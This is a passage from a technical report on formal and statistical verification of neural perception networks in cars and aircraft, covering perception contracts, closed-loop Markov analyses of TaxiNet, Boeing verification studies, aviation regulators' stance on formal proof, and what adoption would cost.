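| Blend at s = 0.41 | 89% | 61% |
| Thinner uniform fog that matches the blend at 10 m | 89% | 32% |

The distant road is almost twice as clear in the blend as it would be in real fog. Anyone who wants to reproduce the failure at s = 0.41 in the simulator therefore cannot simply set the fog to 41%. Ghalan and colleagues tested whether the network reacts to formula fog as it does to the simulator's fog, but report no such test for blends at intermediate strengths.

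The specification does not cover other vehicles, pedestrians or debris, so a certified network could steer smoothly down the middle of its lane and hit a stopped lorry.

### Perception contracts

Some researchers instead start with the moving vehicle, work out how wrong its perception can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, and then check whether the perception is that good. They do this with a perception contract, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define formally in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*.

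Let x be the true state of the vehicle, for example its position in the lane, and let R be a set of safe states in which the vehicle should remain. A contract M assigns to each x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: whenever the vehicle is in a state x in R, under any of the declared environmental conditions, the perception network's estimate lies in M(x).
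2. Correctness: whenever the vehicle is in a state x in R and the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.

If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in R is still in R after one step and, by induction, after every later step. This result covers the closed loop, which the steering bound does not.

In a simple example of a contract, a car corrects its position at each step by moving sideways by half its estimated offset from the lane centre. R is the set of offsets up to 0.6 metres on either side. If the true offset is y and the estimate is e, the next offset is y − e/2. To keep the next offset in R, e must lie between 2y − 1.2 and 2y + 1.2.

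| True offset | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.6 m left | 2.4 m left to 0 |
| centre | 1.2 m left to 1.2 m right |
| 0.6 m right | 0 to 2.4 m right |

At the right-hand edge, the network can overestimate the offset by 1.8 metres without harm, but underestimate it by only 0.6 metres. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 0.6 metres, which would reject some networks that are safe in this car.

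Engineers can prove correctness with established methods because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. They measure conformance on recorded data, because a network verifier can't prove it. As Mitra and colleagues explain for lane detectors, the true state is not an input to the network. Some researchers in their survey use an optimiser that always satisfies correctness and fits the data as well as it can.

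A failed contract can also help define the operational design domain. The procedure starts with a wide range of operating conditions, builds a contract, and narrows the range until both conditions hold. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis identifies operating conditions in which the aircraft can land safely and others that may be dangerous, such as a sun low on the horizon.

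### A contract in fog and rain

Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. They invert the contract to find which true states could have produced the current estimate, and the car acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If the distance to the car in front could be anything from 12 to 20 metres, it brakes as if it were 12.

They tested this in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. One network, YOLO v8n, finds the other vehicle, and another, LaneNet, finds the lane. Three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the real networks, it completed nine, all in clear weather, and failed in all 45 with fog or rain. (The researchers had looked for weather that would make the networks fail, so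 this isn't a typical failure rate.) With the correction switched on, it completed 33 of those 45 and took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues learned the set of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true state and estimate, collected in three hours of simulated driving. On scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their theorem that the corrected car is always safe requires 100%. If the set contained the true state with probability 0.912 for each picture independently, it would do so for all 100 pictures of a drive about once in 10,000 drives. The theorem's assumption therefore almost certainly failed on many of the drives that ended well, so the 33 successes are test results that the theory supports but does not guarantee. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the set missed the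 true state.

The failures also depended heavily on the controller. With the same perception networks and the same correction, one controller recovered in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6. A guarantee about the perception network alone would have been the same for all three controllers.

The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This suits braking better than steering. Braking for a car 12 metres ahead is still safe if the car is actually 20 metres ahead. But if the vehicle may be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the right edge is wrong if the vehicle is actually near the left.

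An engineer could also write a contract for an end-to-end steering network, with M(x) as the set of permitted steering commands at each offset and heading. Sydney Katz and colleagues did something close to this for their taxiing aircraft, using a generator to supply the images. For the arterial, the simulator could draw the clear and foggy pictures at, say, 11 offsets and 9 headings for each of the 133 positions. A verifier would then bound the steering itself over all fog strengths, and a second calculation would check that the car stays in R. This would require about 100 times as many bounds and take hours instead of minutes, and someone would still have to account for the gaps between the grid points. But it would include the car's recovery from an error, which the present certificate leaves out.

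### Closed loops built from measured error rates

A contract treats every permitted error as equally possible, while other methods use how often each error occurs. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input. The researchers ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes, but never put it through a verifier.

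First they divided the taxiway into five positions and the aircraft's heading into three, so that each image has a right answer from a short list. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with a random component that makes mistakes at these rates, and combined it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a standard tool, calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turns more than 35 degrees.

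The first two steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and heading straight should carry on, but with the published error rates the controller keeps it straight only 61% of the time. It turns the aircraft right 27% of the time and left 12%. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and heading right. The network then has a 3.7% chance of making a mistake that causes another right turn, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. Multiplying 27% by 3.7% gives about 1%, and the same sequence to the left adds almost nothing, so this model reaches an error in two steps about once in 100 tries.

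The size of the network does not affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. But the result assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the aircraft will see and that the mix of conditions never changes. The model also samples the error independently at each step, whereas a real network that misreads one image will probably misread the next, taken a moment later in the same light.

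Error rates estimated from a finite sample are also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool, FACT, to turn that uncertainty into confidence intervals for the final probability. They could compute these intervals for only four steps within a two-hour limit, so their estimates for longer journeys have no statistical guarantee.

They also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image if the network's internal values resemble those of earlier mistakes. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and on these the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated risk also fell. When the guard rejects an image, the aircraft takes another, and the model treats the second attempt as independent of the first. This is again optimistic if darkness or rain caused the rejection.

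### When the light changes

The most damaging assumption is that conditions never change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, by Christopher Watson and four colleagues, relaxes it. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network gets the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones, so they built a separate Markov chain for each condition, with a 20-step scenario as the basic unit.

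The table gives the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios in a row, for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 0.030 |
| bright | dark | 0.323 |
| dark | bright | 0.368 |
| dark | dark | 0.551 |
| pooled data | pooled data | 0.307 |

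The last row uses one set of error rates for all the images, as the earlier study did. Its 0.307 is ten times the true figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. The lap average in the steering certificate has the same weakness, since it can mix a good stretch of road with a bad one.

Watson and colleagues also have a rule for journeys whose conditions nobody can predict. Suppose that, from any starting distribution that meets some condition φ, each scenario causes an error with probability at most ε, and that an aircraft which gets through it without an error meets φ again. Then the probability of an error within k scenarios, in any order, is at most

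1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the proof holds with ε = 0.306. The limit then reaches 0.84 after five scenarios, which is too high to be useful as a safety guarantee. For bright scenarios alone, the proof holds with ε = 0.01, and the limit after five is 0.05. This difference is a good reason not to use the system in the dark.

The second example is a model racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner instead of a camera. When perception errors were measured separately for each type of track segment, the worst-case failure probability was 0.069 for four right turns in a row, 0.338 for four left turns in a row, and zero for any number of straight segments. The controller drives every segment safely when given the true state, so the difference comes from how perception errors interact with the shape of the track.

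Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models greatly simplify the real systems. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the individual numbers.

These closed-loop methods include the car's motion, which the steering bound leaves out. But they take the network's behaviour from a finite set of pictures, so they can miss a failure at a fog strength nobody recorded, whereas the steering bound covers every strength in its set.

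### Claims that the bound supports

The table applies to a network that Ghalan and colleagues have certified for fog on the highway.

| Claim | Does the bound support it? | Reason, or what else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Over the recorded poses, no choice of blend strengths shifts the average steering by more than 0.84 degrees | Yes, apart from rounding | This is the proved inequality |
| The shift is below 0.84 degrees at every pose | No | The average can hide large shifts at a few poses |
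| The shift is small between the poses | No | The verifier would have to check every steering command |
| The network steers correctly in clear weather | No | The comparison is with its own output, so this needs drives |
| The network steers the same way in real fog of any density | No | Someone has to compare its steering on blends and on real fog |
| A car that has drifted in fog returns to the lane centre | No | This needs pictures from off-centre positions and a closed-loop analysis |
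| The car keeps its lane in fog on this simulated road | Weakly | The car drove cleanly in all five informative certified cases, but in four of them the network had to do so to enter the study |
| The car keeps its lane on another road or at a higher speed | No | This needs new pictures, a new tolerance and new drives |
| The limit still holds after retraining | No | Someone has to run the verifier again, which takes minutes |
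| The car avoids other road users | No | The specification contains none |

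## What industry and certification bodies do with verification

A steering bound supports few claims about driving, but a company might still pay for one if an assessor accepted it as evidence. Aviation is a good place to look for such acceptance because manufacturers must satisfy an authority before an aircraft carries passengers, and the authorities publish much of their thinking. Airbus, Boeing and Collins Aerospace have taken part in verifying neural networks, but their published work on camera networks is research. No deployed perception network is publicly known to have been approved on the basis of a formal proof.

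The search for such a case covered publications from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), notices from the committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning, and published studies with aerospace companies. It covered cars much less thoroughly. Certification files are also confidential, so an unpublished case could exist.

### A regulator looks at formal methods

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace, a large avionics supplier, completed a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Learning assurance is EASA's name for the evidence a developer has to supply about a trained model, since nobody programmed the model's behaviour line by line. According to EASA, the project concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability (good behaviour under regular inputs), robustness (good behaviour under adverse inputs) and compliance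 with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives.

The demonstration did not involve a camera. It used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. Requirements for such a network are fairly easy to write. For example, an engineer might require that more wear never lengthens the predicted life:

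for every x and every d ≥ 0, f(x + d) ≤ f(x),

where x is the measured wear, d is additional wear and f is the predicted remaining life. A verifier can check this by joining two copies of the network and treating d as one more unknown.

EASA adds that the ForMuLA report recommends no specific method or tool and that formal methods need more research before they can handle high-dimensional models. Camera networks are high-dimensional, so the favourable conclusion applies least to them.

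Collins Aerospace (2023) describes the outcome more boldly in its slides, stating that it proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for objectives validated by EASA. A means of compliance is a way of showing that a product meets a rule. An anticipated one is proposed before the rule exists, so an applicant could not yet count on EASA accepting it.

EASA also planned to use ForMuLA's results in a two-year study of methods for approving machine learning, launched in May 2022. The study's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), carries EASA's name but gives the opinion of three contractors: Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells formal methods for AI. They consider formal methods suitable for checking the stability of a trained model and for determining which states a system can reach. They rate scalability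 as "doable but locally", and they do not think formal methods can yet be used on the training algorithm itself. Most of the tools they surveyed were academic, but a few industrial products were starting to appear.

One of the contractors' three test applications uses images to detect dents and lightning damage on in-service aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. Like the bearing application, it runs on the ground and supports a person's decision, in this case helping inspectors shorten maintenance. The contractors recommend combining formal, statistical and empirical methods, because formal methods give stronger guarantees but often cover only part of the input space.

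### Boeing's image classifier and landing assistant

A 2021 study by Imperial College London and Boeing is closer to in-flight perception. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues verified two networks that Boeing had developed for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA.

One network uses images taken as an aircraft approaches an obstacle to classify the obstacle as a vehicle, a person or something it was never trained on. It has about 100,000 neurons and takes a colour image of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 numbers, as input. Boeing chose the confidence thresholds to balance a false alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%, so the network was far from ready for use.

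The verifier, Venus, turns each question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a),

where y is the neuron's output and a is either 0 or 1. With a = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. The encoding is exact, and a commercial solver searches through the choices of a. For Boeing's network, Venus at first could not even build these constraints efficiently. Kouvaros and colleagues had to rewrite that step to exploit the fact that each neuron in an image network depends on only a few neurons in the layer before it.

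They then picked 20 images that the network classified correctly and tested local robustness, allowing two hours for each.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step out of 255 is about 0.0039. The two smaller changes are then less than one step, so a camera that stores brightness in whole steps could record only the original picture within either limit. At 0.01, which allows changes of two whole steps, Venus proved nothing. The proofs therefore cover almost none of the pictures the aircraft might take. The counterexamples at 0.01 do show real weaknesses, and Boeing could use them for retraining.

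Verifiers have improved since then. The winner of the 2026 competition proved properties of a photograph classifier with a similar number of inputs.

Boeing's other network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its only eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of one other vehicle, and it estimates the probability of a collision. If the probability is above 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing. Venus cannot process the sigmoid function that produces the probability, so the researchers converted the threshold to one on the sigmoid's input, which is at least ln 3 (about 1.10) exactly when the probability is at least 0.75.

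Venus completed every check of the landing network in less than a second, while proofs for the image classifier took about 2,500 seconds on average, even at the smallest change. With the largest variation tested, the landing network's answer stayed correct in all 50 safe situations and in 45 of 50 collision situations. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some of the five failures are not errors, because moving the vehicles far enough can turn a collision into a safe landing. As with ACAS Xu, the counterexamples showed that both the requirement and the network needed review.

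### Networks that replace a known function

Aerospace companies have found it easier to verify surrogates, which are networks that approximate an existing calculation when the original is too slow or takes too much memory. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes checks on surrogates and ties them to an aim of the forthcoming aviation standard, the absence of unintended functionality. Ducoffe was also one of Elboher's Airbus co-authors on the taxiing study.

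Her local stability check takes an input X and an input set Ω around it, drawn with a width of 5% of X. Each output fᵢ has a lower limit lᵢ(X) and an upper limit uᵢ(X). For any Z in Ω, let

g(Z; X) = the largest, over all outputs i, of fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X) and lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z).

The network passes if g never exceeds zero. If the limits on an output are 48 and 52 and the output can reach 52.3, then g reaches 0.3 and the check fails. The formula gives the size of the worst violation, which is more informative than a plain pass or fail.

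For networks with a few bounded inputs, Collins Aerospace goes further and tries to prove accuracy. In a talk hosted by the software company MathWorks, it presents a method that divides the input space into regions and asks a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. One way to set this up is as follows. Let h be the function the network should reproduce, and suppose h changes by at most K per unit of input. In a region with centre c that extends r in each direction,

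|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x) − h(c)| + K × r.

To prove that the error stays below τ, the verifier only has to show that f(x) is within τ − K × r of the single number h(c). With τ = 0.5, K = 10 and r = 0.01, f(x) must be within 0.4 of h(c). If the proof fails for a region, the engineer can divide that region again.

Unlike a local robustness proof, a proof like this compares the network's output with the right answer, and an assessor would most like to have this kind of proof for a camera. But it requires a function h that gives the right answer for every input, and nobody has one for images. It also requires the network to have few inputs, because dividing each of just five inputs into 20 parts gives 3.2 million regions.

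In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, proposes approximating the set of inputs in the operational design domain by a convex hull, the smallest set without dents that contains all the recorded points. A hull excludes many impossible combinations that a separate interval for each input would allow, such as cruising speed at ground level. Existing verifiers can use the hull directly because every point in it is a weighted average of recorded points, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one.

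The blends of clear and foggy pictures that Ghalan and colleagues used form the convex hull of two points. Convex hulls work badly for unrelated camera pictures. If one picture has a pedestrian on the left and another has a pedestrian on the right, the hull includes a halfway blend with two transparent pedestrians. No camera would normally take that picture.

### What the aviation rules ask for

EASA has not finished its rules for AI, which it has divided into a general framework, a set of "acceptable means of compliance" with guidance, and changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The acceptable means of compliance matter most for verification, because applicants can learn from them in advance which kinds of evidence EASA will accept. If they included formal proofs, companies would have a much stronger reason to produce them than research reports provide.

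In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The following June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its technical guidance, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. That category would include an aircraft that taxis itself by camera without anyone watching.

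EASA's latest outline is a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). The agency asks for evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, including verification and validation, robustness testing, monitoring and control of changes. It also wants authorities to ask how a developer has verified a model's performance, generalisation and robustness. The paper never mentions formal proof. A developer could presumably submit a proof as evidence of robustness, but could also submit test results.

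The same paper contains a principle that could make proofs more expensive. If an organisation relies on the output of an AI-based tool without checking it independently, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. Most verifiers are not AI-based, so the principle does not apply to them directly, but the reasoning does, because an organisation that replaces a series of tests with a verifier's "holds" verdict is relying on the verifier. The penalties in the 2026 competition show why an assessor would want evidence about the tool. A separate proof checker might be easier to qualify than the verifier.

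The industry's own standard has also been slow to arrive. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one document with two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. It is unclear whether the committee met that target. EUROCAE lists a companion document with supporting information as a draft due in June 2027.

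An aerospace company that wants to use formal verification has objectives to meet but little official advice on how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says of EASA's concepts in general that there are currently no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods a developer should use.

The US Federal Aviation Administration is exploring a different approach, called Overarching Properties. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues, of GE Aerospace and its sister companies, apply it to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Under this approach, the developer argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out, and that anything extra in the system is harmless, rather than following a prescribed set of activities. A proof could support the second claim but would do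 little to support the first, which involves the specification problem.

### Standards outside aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the most directly relevant standard. It explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but does not require organisations to verify them. In slides that EASA hosts, Numalis, then a 23-person company in Montpellier, calls itself the editor of the ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. Companies that sell a method often help to write the standard for it, and they usually know the subject best, but their involvement makes the standard's existence weak evidence of demand from manufacturers.

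ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to road vehicles alongside ISO 21448, calls for an argument that AI components are acceptably safe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a complete safety case. All three standards give manufacturers considerable freedom in choosing evidence, and none requires a formal proof about a perception network.

| Document | Status | Role of formal proof |
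|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI specifications | proposed in November 2025 | absent from EASA's September 2026 outline; no settled credit |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft in 2025, publication planned for June 2026 | credit unclear |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | published in 2023 | explains how to use it, voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | published in 2022 | permitted |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in 2024 | permitted |
| UL 4600 | first published in 2020 | permitted |

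Even where formal verification is permitted, the manufacturer still has to explain why the proved property matters for safety. Khlaaf and Ryan could not find that link for local robustness.

### Tools and suppliers

No company entered the 2026 competition. Of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list, 12 come from universities or public research institutes and one from an unaffiliated developer. Two years earlier, EASA's contractors also found that most tools were academic.

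PyRAT is probably the clearest example of a tool moving from research to industry. CEA-List distributes it under a closed-source licence, and it came third in the 2026 competition. A closed tool can suit a company that wants support and a contract, but an outside assessor cannot inspect its code without CEA-List's agreement. Some open tools also depend on commercial software. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needs a Gurobi solver licence for some problems, and two other tools need MATLAB.

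MathWorks also sells its own verification functions for neural networks. Safe Intelligence, a London company, sells verification too, and its founder, Alessio Lomuscio, co-wrote the Boeing study. Numalis advertises software to measure robustness and prepare AI systems for compliance. The existence of these companies shows that investors or customers see some value in the method, but not that any customer has used a proof to get a camera network approved. A supplier with such a customer would have every reason to say so.

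### What driverless-car companies rely on

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes both the structure of its safety case and its crash statistics. The safety case combines hazard analysis, simulation, tests on closed tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. In 2025, the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

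Those miles are about 91 million km, roughly a seventh of the 662 million km per fatal accident in the German motorway figures from an earlier section. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.14 fatal accidents over the distance, and a vehicle only as safe as they are would have an 87% chance of having none. The exact figures would differ on city streets, but they show why Waymo's comparison relies on more frequent events, such as injuries and airbag deployments, for which tens of millions of miles are enough to show a difference.

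This evidence has an advantage over any proof in this field because it measures what happens on the road, with real cameras and pedestrians. But Waymo could collect it only by driving, and it combines results from different software versions. A proof about a perception network would be most useful before a new version has driven anywhere.

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, announced a safety programme called Halos in 2025. It covers chips, software and simulation, and includes a laboratory that inspects customers' systems. The inspections mostly check how a manufacturer builds and tests a system, and passing them does not require a guarantee that covers every image in a set.

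Mobileye does use formal reasoning, but for driving decisions. The researchers who calculated the test of 30 billion miles also proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that includes a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B).

Here v is the speed of the following car and w that of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst. The following car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes as hard as B. With both cars at 15 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²,

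d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres.

If the gap is at least that large and both cars stay within the assumed limits, a few lines of mechanics prove that the following car will not hit the one in front. Every quantity in the rule is physical, so the specification problem does not arise.

However, the rule assumes that the distance and both speeds supplied by perception are correct. If the network reports a gap of 30 metres when the true gap is 20, the car will calculate that it satisfies the rule when it is actually 5.7 metres too close. Mobileye addresses perception errors with redundancy, using separate subsystems that should rarely make the same mistake. Although the company is comfortable with formal proofs, it supports this approach with statistics instead.

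### What adoption would cost

The computing need not be expensive. Ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition ran on a rented machine with a single 24 GB graphics card, and the steering bounds of Ghalan and colleagues took minutes. Verifying larger networks when every pixel can change slightly can take far longer. With changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the Boeing check took about 31 hours for 20 images, including 24 hours on queries that timed out. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 650 days on one machine or about a week on a hundred machines. A large manufacturer could afford that, but the proofs would still cover only changes smaller than one brightness step.

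Skilled people may be the scarcer resource. Kouvaros and colleagues had to change the verifier before it could process Boeing's network, and Ghalan and colleagues had to abandon their first fog model and train small networks specially. The work requires people who understand verification algorithms, cameras and vehicle hazards. Companies can hire or train such people, but those people could instead improve simulations or find failures in recorded drives.

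A carmaker may not have the weights, either, because many carmakers buy perception systems from suppliers that treat the trained network as a trade secret. The supplier could run the verifier and share the result, but the carmaker would then have to trust the supplier's tool, its input set and its claim that the verified network is the one in the product. An independent assessor with access to the weights could solve this, but that would require another contract and give another party access to the secret.

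Aircraft software changes slowly, so an airframe maker might accept a month of verification before each release, but a carmaker that retrains its network every few weeks would need the process to run automatically. Rerunning a proof is easy to automate as long as the proof succeeds. When a retrained network fails a property that its predecessor satisfied, someone has to find out whether the new network is worse or the bound is merely looser. If a new version finds more pedestrians but its worst average steering shift in fog rises from 0.80 to 0.90 degrees, over the limit of 0.84, the manufacturer has to decide whether to release it.
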